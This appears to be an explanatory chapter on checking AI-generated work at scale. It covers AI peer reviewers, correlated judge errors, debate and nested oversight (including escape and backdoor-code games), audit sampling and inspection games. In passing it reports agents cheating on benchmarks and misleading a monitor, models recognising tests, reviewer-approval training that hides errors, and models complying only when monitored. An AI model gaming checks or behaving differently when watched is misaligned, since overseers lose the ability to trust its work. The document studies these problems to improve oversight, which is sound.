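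The project studied simple laws for an operation that combines two things into one, as addition does. One such law is that *x* combined with *y* gives the same result as *y* combined with *x*. The contributors took 4,694 laws and asked, for every pair, whether every operation that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes about 22 million questions, far too many for people to answer one by one.

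They needed direct proofs for only about 10,700 of the implications. The other 8.2 million or so true ones followed by logic, because if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. That is an average of more than 700 inferred implications for each one proved directly. Negative answers can be inferred similarly. If A implies B but not C, then B cannot imply C, because A would then imply C too.

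In the propagation model, this project's transfers have no chance of failing, so a chain of 20 steps is as reliable as a single step. A false seed could still have undermined thousands of conclusions, so the project required a Lean proof of the seeds, whether they came from people or automated provers.

OpenAI's release could not have copied this design completely. A short program can write all 4,694 laws in Lean in the same format, so a formal statement is unlikely to mean something unintended. But each of OpenAI's 372 families has its own definitions, so someone has to compare every formal statement with the theorem it is supposed to express. OpenAI could still have applied the rule about seeds by first formalising the results that other manuscripts depend on, and holding back the dependent manuscripts until those results had passed.

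### First Proof

On 5 February 2026, in an earlier test called the First Proof challenge, 11 mathematicians published ten research problems they had already solved and gave entrants about a week to solve them with AI. They released their own solutions on 14 February. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that it was too early to say how many problems AI had solved without human help.

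OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), where it acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The company at first believed that six of the ten attempts were probably correct. After the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, it concluded that one of the six was wrong. It considered the other five very likely to be correct, and some of the remaining attempts were still under review.

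With only one wrong proof among six, the true error rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 64%. The model behind the October release is also much newer, since OpenAI began training it on 28 August. The design is more instructive than the error rate. The organisers chose the problems before anyone ran a model, and OpenAI published an attempt at every one, so readers could see the failures as well as the successes. Knowledgeable people at OpenAI had also believed a false proof until outsiders examined it.

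Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians' mood at the start of that year as closer to wonder than shock. By October, the concern was who would read the results.

### Publishing before review

OpenAI says it published when it did mainly to help other researchers make progress and to share details about computing and attempted problems in the interest of scientific openness. In the repository, it describes the manuscripts as raw research data. It also warned that some results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

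There is also a practical case for releasing manuscripts quickly. A mathematician who has spent years on a problem would want to know that someone may have solved it, even if the proof still needs checking. Experts outside the company can look for errors in a manuscript only once it is published. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, told Scientific American that the release marked the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

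The critics object mainly that OpenAI left the checking to people who had not agreed to do it. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. A colleague of the Monash University mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at did a better job of citing other people's work.

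The Association for Human Mathematics went further and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It called the release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power. A boycott would reduce the free labour OpenAI receives, but it would also leave the errors in the manuscripts for anyone who uses them.

OpenAI plans to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI, but had announced no dates when it published the manuscripts. Paying for an audit of the unformalised results would address the complaint more directly, because the money would go towards work that the release created.

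Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, proposed a simpler remedy. According to Infobae, he told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. By the estimate above, mathematicians would then have had about 156 main results to examine, with no need to check the arguments. The other manuscripts could have followed as their formal proofs became available. Some might have waited a long time, and a few may be too hard to formalise at present, so OpenAI would eventually have needed another way to release those. The plan would have caused some delay, but it would have prevented the three withdrawals.

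Mathematicians had already complained about haste in September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. More than 8,000 signed a statement criticising the company for leaving no time for proper writing or for citing earlier work. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. The company denied this.

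On 21 September, OpenAI introduced a panel of mathematicians, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI calls the group independent, although OpenAI formed it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. On 29 September, the group recommended that AI companies publish mathematical results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing they used, and not turn breakthroughs into marketing.

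OpenAI followed this advice only in part. It published within about a week and gave an average figure for computing, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company released neither the prompts nor the computing time for individual problems. OpenAI also did not name the model. Engadget says the advisory group confirmed the breakthroughs, but this appears to be a mistake. International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed the findings, and OpenAI's announcement claims only that the company consulted the group.

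According to Engadget, the group also recommended using the usual academic channels, but OpenAI used its own repository. arXiv, one of the usual channels, limits submissions to two a month, so a single submitter would need about 30 years to post all 722 manuscripts. OpenAI says it is looking for an alternative to its repository that the mathematical community would host and that would meet the group's guidelines.

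The missing prompts make it harder to judge both the model and the mathematics. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. A valid Lean proof would show that a theorem is true, but not how many attempts the model made or how much help it had.

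## Experiments with AI systems as reviewers

Proof checkers like Lean cannot verify most AI outputs, so the first reviewer is often another model. The reviewing model can approve an output, criticise it or escalate it to a human expert.

An automated judge decides by itself, so if it approves a wrong output, no expert sees the mistake before release. A critic writes comments for a person, who makes the decision and can ignore a bad comment but still has to look at every output. If a critic halved the time each review takes, the experts in the running example could review 10,000 of the 100,000 outputs. The other 90,000 would still go out without human review, and only a judge could check them.

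An AI critic can also comment on human reviewers' work. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 covering more than 20,000 reviews, a language model suggested improvements to human reviewers' reports. According to Liora, 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, which became more detailed. The added detail doesn't show that they found more errors in the papers.

### How good AI reviewers are

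Speed and price are no longer obstacles to AI review. AI Agent Research Hub's *AI Review Pilot at AAAI-26* describes how a large AI conference produced AI reviews of 22,977 submissions within a day, for less than a dollar each. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures.

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University obtained an even more favourable result in 2026. They work at the institute behind rapidPeer, a service that gives researchers double-blind reviews of their drafts and pays its reviewers well. Inside Higher Ed reports that they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers, submitted between 2019 and 2026, and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a counterpart to each review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared each pair using rapidPeer's criteria and rated the AI review higher every time. Three former editors of leading journals compared ten randomly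 chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of cases.

If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87% means 26 of 30 verdicts. Even if those verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 70% to 95%, and with only ten pairs it should be wider. The editors' verdicts are still the better evidence, because the 100% comes from a model that may be biased toward model-written text. Some of the older papers have probably been published since, so Claude's training data may also include corrected versions. The study has not been peer reviewed, but the researchers had little reason to want this result. King said they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and that rapidPeer will now have to change what it does.

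The study compared the quality of the reviews, so it cannot show how many faults each reviewer missed. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured that by planting errors in real papers and giving them to 12 AI reviewing systems. A panel of language models decided whether each review had caught each error. To check the panel, one of the researchers judged the reviews of a single astrophysics paper by hand, without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher found that the systems had caught 31.1% of the errors, while the panel put the figure at 34.8%. They agreed on 127 of 132 decisions, and in the other five only the panel counted the error as caught.

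A judge with a catch rate of 31% would reduce the error rate in the running example only from 3% to about 2.1%. One paper is weak evidence, and people might have missed just as many of those errors. Even an AI review that is better than a human one can miss most errors.

Part of the advantage of AI reviews comes from their length. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews. GPT's reviews also covered more of the concerns that other human reviewers had raised, but this lead nearly disappeared after adjusting for length. GPT raised 46% of the concerns classed as essential and 12% of the minor ones. An expert searching for the few essential points among 36 may lose much of the time the AI review was supposed to save.

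An AI reviewer's scores depend heavily on its instructions. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) had five models score 120 ICLR papers. With a standard prompt, all five gave average scores 0.4 to 2.9 points higher than the human reviewers' average. With a strict prompt, three scored below the humans, one was about level, and one, a Gemini model, was still 1.7 points higher. The Gemini model's ranking of the papers had a correlation with the human ranking of 0.45 under one prompt and 0.46 under the other. An organisation could use such a model with either prompt to rank outputs for its experts, but if it approved everything above a fixed score, it would release far more under the standard prompt.

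### Papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents as researchers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, and their experiment also shows how AI reviewers judge poor work. Two research teams had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. Kirgis and colleagues gave the central question of each paper to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing time for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's attempt as if it were a conference submission.

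One paper scored 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the other scored 1, a "strong reject". The experts objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that the experiments did not support, and writing that was very hard to follow. Expert review matters here because conference review is a noisy standard. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

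While working, the agents sent drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, and to outside AI reviewing tools. The separate reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but its usual verdict, "weak reject", was milder than the experts' scores. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

The AI reviews named many of the faults the experts later found. The experts considered the hand-picked and artificial data especially damaging, while the AI reviews listed it among many minor complaints. The agents then gave all the complaints about equal weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the study.

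Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well. There were only two papers, and the experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

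This result fits with King and Worthington's if AI reviewers are better at listing faults than at weighing them. James Zou, a researcher interviewed by Stanford HAI, similarly says AI review is strongest on errors that can be checked objectively and weaker on whether research is new or significant. An AI critic can be useful even if it weighs faults poorly, because a person does the weighing, whereas an AI judge has to weigh them to reach a verdict. King and Worthington suggest a middle option, in which a journal editor reads the paper, an AI review and the author's reply, and asks for a human review only if necessary.

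### What a second judge adds

In the running example, a judge that misses 20% of the errors leaves 0.6% of outputs wrong if people correct everything it flags. A second judge, like a second human reader, helps most when it misses different errors from the first. If each judge misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*).

| Judges | Errors missed, out of 3,000 | Residual error rate |
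|---|---|---|
| One | 600 | 0.60% |
| Two, independent | 120 | 0.12% |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 360 | 0.36% |
| Two with the same blind spots | 600 | 0.60% |

These figures assume that the experts can review every flagged output, which they often can't. If a single judge also flags 5% of the correct outputs, it flags 7,250 outputs in total. Experts who review 5,000 of those at random see about 1,655 errors.

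A second, independent judge helps the experts choose what to review first. They start with the roughly 2,160 outputs that both judges flag, of which 1,920 are wrong. They spend the rest of their budget on outputs that only one judge flagged and see about 2,190 errors in all. If the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first, it flags the same 7,250 outputs, and the experts still see about 1,655 errors.

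Planted errors can be used to measure how often two judges miss the same errors. If each judge misses 20 of 100 planted errors and their misses are independent, about 4 errors should be missed by both. If 15 are missed by both, the correlation between their misses is about 0.7, and the pair would leave 0.45% of outputs wrong in the running example.

The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues showed that human reviewers who see the same AI suggestions are not independent of each other. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* suggests giving the AI assessment to only one of two reviewers, so that the editor also gets a review written without it.

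### How alike models' mistakes are

A judge from a different company may still not be independent of the model it reviews. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a measure of how similar two models' answers are. It adjusts for the agreement expected when two accurate models are both right.

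For each multiple-choice question, the measure multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to the same option and adds up the results across the options. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. The final score is

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always fully confident. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 85%, the score is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. Independent models score 0, and models that give identical, fully confident answers score 1.

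Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

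In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, for which the researchers had the correct answers, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. The bias also occurred between models from different families, so it isn't enough to stop a model from judging models from its own family.

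The researchers also compared 130 models, divided into five groups by accuracy. The mistakes of the more accurate models were more alike, even though each comparison used only models from different developers. If this trend continues, shared errors will become more common just as people find it harder to spot mistakes without AI help.

The study by Goel and colleagues shows only that a model's similarity to its judge correlates with favourable judgments. Proving that similarity causes them would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse. The study also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, using models from 2024 or early 2025. An organisation choosing a second judge today should test the overlap on its own outputs.

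### Judging work beyond the reviewer's ability

Even independent judges may all miss an error that is too hard for any of them to recognise. Researchers have proposed several ways to supervise work that a reviewer could not do alone. Many of these methods depend on the work being easier to check than to produce.

Saunders and colleagues (2022) studied critique, in which a model points to a specific fault and a reviewer who would not otherwise have found it checks whether it is real. A correct critique may not be enough, though. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers told the agents about the right faults, but the agents responded badly.

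In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. A model defending a false answer faces an opponent looking for weak points in that answer. Studies from 2024 found that debate could make judges more accurate, but the studies tested only a few models.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested many more combinations of debaters and judges. Each debate had three rounds, and the judge saw only the arguments, without any source text. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, but on a fourth, more capable models were not much better in either role. The overall pattern suggests that persuasive skill does not automatically defeat a good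 judge. But the method assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, and two advanced models might cooperate to mislead the judge.

Weak-to-strong supervision trains a stronger model on labels from a weaker one. Burns and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 and found that the stronger model can outperform the weaker one. Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks. The table shows the average results.

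| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stronger model before training | 75.1% |
| Weaker supervisor, already trained on the task | 79.2% |
| Stronger model trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Stronger model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The student avoided many of its supervisor's mistakes, correctly answering 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the model trained on correct labels got right. It also learned from the supervisor, correctly answering 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the model trained on correct labels got wrong. Students gained more when they differed more from their supervisors, though much of that pattern disappeared after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. A model trained on imperfect labels may therefore be more accurate than those labels, but only an independent test can show whether it is.

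The usual measure of success is the share of the gap between supervisor and fully trained student that the method closes. In the table, the gap is 7.1 points and the student closes 3.3, or about 46%. In 2026, Anthropic used AI agents to try to improve such methods. Jengar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of the gap in five days, while human researchers had closed 23% in seven. These tasks had correct answers for scoring each attempt, which people would often lack when supervising stronger systems in practice.

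### Chains of overseers

A weak model may be unable to oversee a much stronger one but able to oversee one slightly stronger than itself. If that model passes review, it can oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call such a chain nested scalable oversight and tried to estimate how often it would work.

They represented oversight as games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. The models played both roles, and the researchers gave each model a separate rating for each role using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

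1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

With equal ratings, the chance is 50%. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then related these ratings to general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected ratings to stay flat among models too weak to play, rise in a straight line with general ability above that level, and flatten again once models played so well that further ability made no difference. The results from a simple counting game roughly matched this pattern. In some of the other games, a straight line fitted the results well enough.

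| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
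| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseers improve, the escaping AI does not | 9.4% |

The last column gives the best estimate for a chain of any length whose final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. To see how a chain can help, suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds a point of skill in either role. Against an opponent with 400 more points of general ability, the overseer loses this advantage and wins half the time.

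With one intermediate model halfway between them, each overseer keeps a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time. Both steps succeed 58% of the time, a higher success rate than with a single step. With three steps, the rate falls to 56%, because the smaller gaps no longer make up for the added chance of failure.

A chain lowers the overseer's chance of winning if the game favours the opponent. If the opponent has a 100-point advantage at equal ability, the overseer has a 5.3% chance of winning in one step but only a 2.3% chance of winning both steps of a two-step chain. An organisation therefore needs to know how overseers and opponents compare at equal ability before it builds a chain.

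The estimates in the table are low, and the figure for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. But these estimates are not forecasts. In the games with hidden code, even the strongest attackers rarely won more than half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10.0% estimate probably depends on extending the fitted lines to stronger models than the researchers tested. More capable attackers did better because more of their code worked, not because they were better at hiding malicious code.

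Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results of chains by multiplying the steps' chances of success. In a real chain, one step may affect the next, which could compound errors or reduce them. Role-playing an escape is also very different from escaping. The opponents in these games were following instructions to win, so the rates are weak evidence of how well a chain would catch honest mistakes.

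A chain would also have to work repeatedly. If every new generation of models needed its own chain and each chain had a 90% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them had succeeded would drop below half at the seventh generation.

### Checking methods instead of outputs

People can also review the tests that outputs have to pass. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents searched for training methods that make models behave better. The study covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and revealing private information.

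For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before it knew the result. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored that model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see one another's results and build on them. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one more benchmark for each behaviour from them.

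The agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could have checked by rerunning them. Instead, people inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten behaviours, they had 2,000 to 3,000 items to inspect. Scoring all 1,601 methods on four benchmarks each, with an average of about 200 test examples per benchmark, would produce about 1.3 million answers.

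A faulty benchmark can do as much damage as a bad seed, because the agents will optimise every later method for it. Inspecting 25 examples gives limited protection, because even if they were chosen at random and all were sound, up to about 11% of the benchmark's examples could still be faulty.

For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. For further tests, the researchers chose whichever of the leading methods did best on that benchmark. These methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI system holds simulated conversations with a model to provoke misconduct.

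Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had proposed one. But unlike the researchers, the agents could learn from their scores and try again. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it look somewhat better than it is.

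The check on side effects was loose. The researchers rejected a method if the trained model did clearly worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. With the number of questions they used, a score had to fall by about 11 to 13 points for the check to catch it. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten passed. People who use such tests to approve a method also need to decide how large a loss the tests must be able to detect.

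Because earlier automated researchers had cheated, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 examine the full record of each attempt afterwards. It identified cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, the agent copied the format of a benchmark into the training data or tried to mislead the monitor. A few attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the researchers reported.

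The monitor was the same model as the agents it was checking, and Petri used another Claude model both to hold the conversations and to judge them. Goel and colleagues' results give reason to worry that models used this way share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal cheating in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. People could check by reading a random sample of the 1,562 attempts that the monitor cleared. If they found no cheating in 300 of them, the rule of three would put the share of cleared attempts that involved cheating below about 1%.

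In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for Petri, so a fair comparison would need a different test.

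Kirgis and colleagues also used Opus 4.8. Their agents worked on open-ended questions, with no benchmark to measure their progress, and experts rejected both papers. Approving tests in advance can save people a great deal of reviewing, but only for work that a test can score, and an expert still has to read the rest.

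## When the system under review can respond to it

Every estimate from an audit sample assumes that the generator produced the audited and unaudited outputs in the same way. Protein labels meet this assumption because a label doesn't change when a curator picks it for review. An AI system's outputs may not meet it if the system's training depends on reviewers' verdicts, or if the system can tell a test from ordinary work.

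How much this matters depends on how the organisation draws its sample. If the system finishes 100,000 outputs and experts then pick 400 at random, the system could not have treated those 400 differently, so the sample still represents the rest. A test set written before release doesn't give this protection, because test questions can look different from real work.

### Training on reviewers' verdicts

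Suppose that half of the 3,000 errors in the running example are plain slips, of which reviewers catch 80%, and half are breaches of technical rules, of which they catch 30%. Reviewers auditing a random sample would then find errors in 1.65% of outputs on average. Now suppose the company trains the system to produce outputs that reviewers approve.

| Situation | Plain slips | Rule errors | True error rate | Rate the audit finds |
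|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3.0% | 1.65% |
| Plain slips fall by 80% | 300 | 1,500 | 1.8% | 0.69% |
| Plain slips fall by 80%, rule errors rise by 80% | 300 | 2,700 | 3.0% | 1.05% |

In the last row, the audit shows an improvement of more than a third, although as many outputs are wrong as before. This can happen without the system planning it, because training favours whatever reviewers approve, including the errors they overlook. The organisation would therefore have to remeasure its auditors' catch rate for each kind of error after each round of training.

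### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

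These models were answering a direct question, so Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would detect unprompted. They did not study whether models act on what they detect. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar distinction in the internal activity of six models, which a simple classifier could use to separate test prompts from deployment prompts.

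A model can become more aware that it is being tested even when nobody trains it to. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported on an experimental stretch of training for the o3 model. The training tasks included no alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Even so, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was probably in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

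*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, follows up on that result. The model also reasoned more about how tasks were graded or monitored, on both kinds of test. This did not reliably improve its behaviour. In many of the alignment tests, it misbehaved at least as often as before. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

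But reading a model's reasoning may not settle the matter. In one test, later training cut this kind of reasoning from 54.9% of cases to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet say whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or only stopped writing such thoughts down.

Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested matters less than it might seem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. Both can be right, because even if awareness may seldom change behaviour, an evaluator with only test results cannot tell when it has. *Measuring Reward-Seeking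 via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) looked for models that recognised a test of their preferences and then openly chose against the stated grader. This was rare in models from the o3 line and markedly more common in GPT-5.5, though only with one placement of the instructions.

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) shows how training could widen the gap between a model's compliance when it is monitored and when it is not. The researchers gave a model goals that conflicted with a company's rules, then rewarded it for following the rules in episodes that were all visibly monitored. In that setting, a model that always follows the rules earns the same reward as one that follows them only when monitored, so the reward cannot favour the first. The gap in compliance between monitored and unmonitored episodes grew from 1–18 percentage points, depending on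 the task, to 43–95. A comparison model without the implanted goals showed no gap in two of the three tasks, so the training alone did not produce the effect in those tasks.

An organisation can have a measurement problem whatever the model's motives. NIST, the American standards institute, takes this view of models that cheat on evaluations. Whether a solution went against the evaluator's intent affects the validity of the result, regardless of what the model intended.

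### When a violation pays

Since the arms control debates of the 1960s, game theorists have studied inspections of people and states that may prefer to break a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, which now also covers accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives the basic condition using different symbols.

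Let *a* be the share of outputs audited and *d* the chance that an audit of a violation detects it. A violation brings a gain *g* if nobody detects it and a penalty *P* if somebody does, while compliance brings 0. The average result of a violation is then (1 − *ad*)*g* − *adP*, so a violation does not pay when

*ad* > *g* / (*g* + *P*).

With *g* = 1 and *P* = 9, the right-hand side is 10%. If audits detect half of the violations they cover, the organisation has to audit more than 20% of outputs. At the running example's 5% audit rate, *ad* is 2.5%, and the penalty would have to be more than 39 times the gain.

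Better detection helps as much as more auditing, because the chance of finding a deficiency is the share of controls inspected multiplied by the detection rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and detects 80% of the deficiencies in them. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given deficiency in one audit and a 68.6% chance over three. The book recommends raising the detection rate or aiming inspections better before hiring more auditors, since automated checks cost almost nothing to repeat.

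The condition assumes that the inspected party can't tell in advance which outputs will be audited. Suppose the organisation audits 30% of outputs, above the required 20%, but the system recognises half of those audits and complies whenever it does. The audit rate among the remaining outputs is then about 18%, which is too low to deter violations.

Munich's public transport had a version of this problem. In Avenhaus's model, inspectors should check passengers with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine, so a fare of 3 and a fine of 60 would call for checking 5% of them. The real figures in Munich roughly fitted the formula, so the fines should have paid for the inspectors, but they covered only about half the cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before being checked.

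Announcing how often audits take place can still help. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) points out that people facing hidden inspections respond to what they believe the audit rate is, which may be lower than the real rate. Avenhaus shows that when inspections can raise false alarms, full compliance is not stable in his basic game, but becomes stable if the inspector commits to a policy and announces it credibly. An organisation can therefore publish its audit rate while keeping secret which outputs it will audit.

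Heavier penalties can have a perverse effect if the auditors also respond to incentives. In a model by Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, one AI system produces answers, and another decides whether to audit them. The auditor earns a reward for each bad answer it catches and pays for each audit and each false alarm. When neither system can gain by changing its behaviour, the share of good answers is

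(catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost).

With values of 10, 1 and 2, this comes to 75%. The formula doesn't include the penalty for bad answers. A heavier penalty leads only to fewer audits, because auditors who rarely find anything have little reason to look. Agarwal and colleagues note that this balance is generally unstable, so they adjust both sets of rewards during training. This cut made-up code from a small model by up to 52%. With human auditors, an organisation can avoid the problem more simply by fixing the audit rate in advance and not judging auditors by how much they find.

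### What a penalty means for an AI system

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for an AI agent that suffers a loss *L* when an audit exposes a misleading proposal. The derivation works for any *L* but doesn't specify what the loss would be, which is less obvious for a model than for a fare dodger, who loses money.

Agarwal and colleagues call a system "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the system reasons about rewards. Under this definition, the inspection condition predicts which behaviour training strengthens, and there is a penalty only if the developer retrains the model on audit results. Otherwise, *P* is 0, the right-hand side of the condition is 1, and no realistic audit rate is high enough.

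"Deterrence" may be the wrong word for the effect of a training update, which changes a system instead of punishing it. Announcing a penalty won't affect a system that doesn't weigh consequences, but some models do seem to take stated consequences into account. In one of OpenAI's tests, signs of awareness rose during training when the instructions said that a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when they said that a low score would. This is evidence about the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show that a threat deters a model the way a fine deters a passenger.

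The condition is better justified for the company that supplies the system, because the company can lose a contract or pay damages. The condition does not cover honest mistakes, which bring no gain and which penalties cannot deter.

### Rare and irreversible failures

Random audits measure common errors well and usually miss rare ones. If experts audit 5% of outputs and *k* outputs are bad in total, the chance that the audit includes at least one bad output is 1 − 0.95^*k*.

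| Bad outputs among all outputs | Chance of finding at least one | Same, if auditors recognise only half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 60 | 95% | 78% |

The organisation would have to audit 95% of all outputs to have a 95% chance of finding a single bad one. By the rule of three, a clean audit of 5,000 outputs is compatible with about 60 serious failures among the 100,000.

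With a 5% audit rate, the system will on average have produced 20 bad outputs by the time the auditors see one. This may be tolerable for documents, such as database entries with good provenance records, because the organisation can look for the other 19 and correct them. But if the outputs are actions, such as deleting a customer's data or sending a password to an outside server, the harm from all 20 has already happened.

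Under the cost rule, the threshold for review falls as the harm rises. If an action would cost 200,000 instead of the 200 assumed earlier, the threshold drops from 6.25% to about 1 in 16,000. The review also has to happen before the action. A later audit can estimate how often such failures occur and help prevent the next one, but it can't reduce the damage already done.

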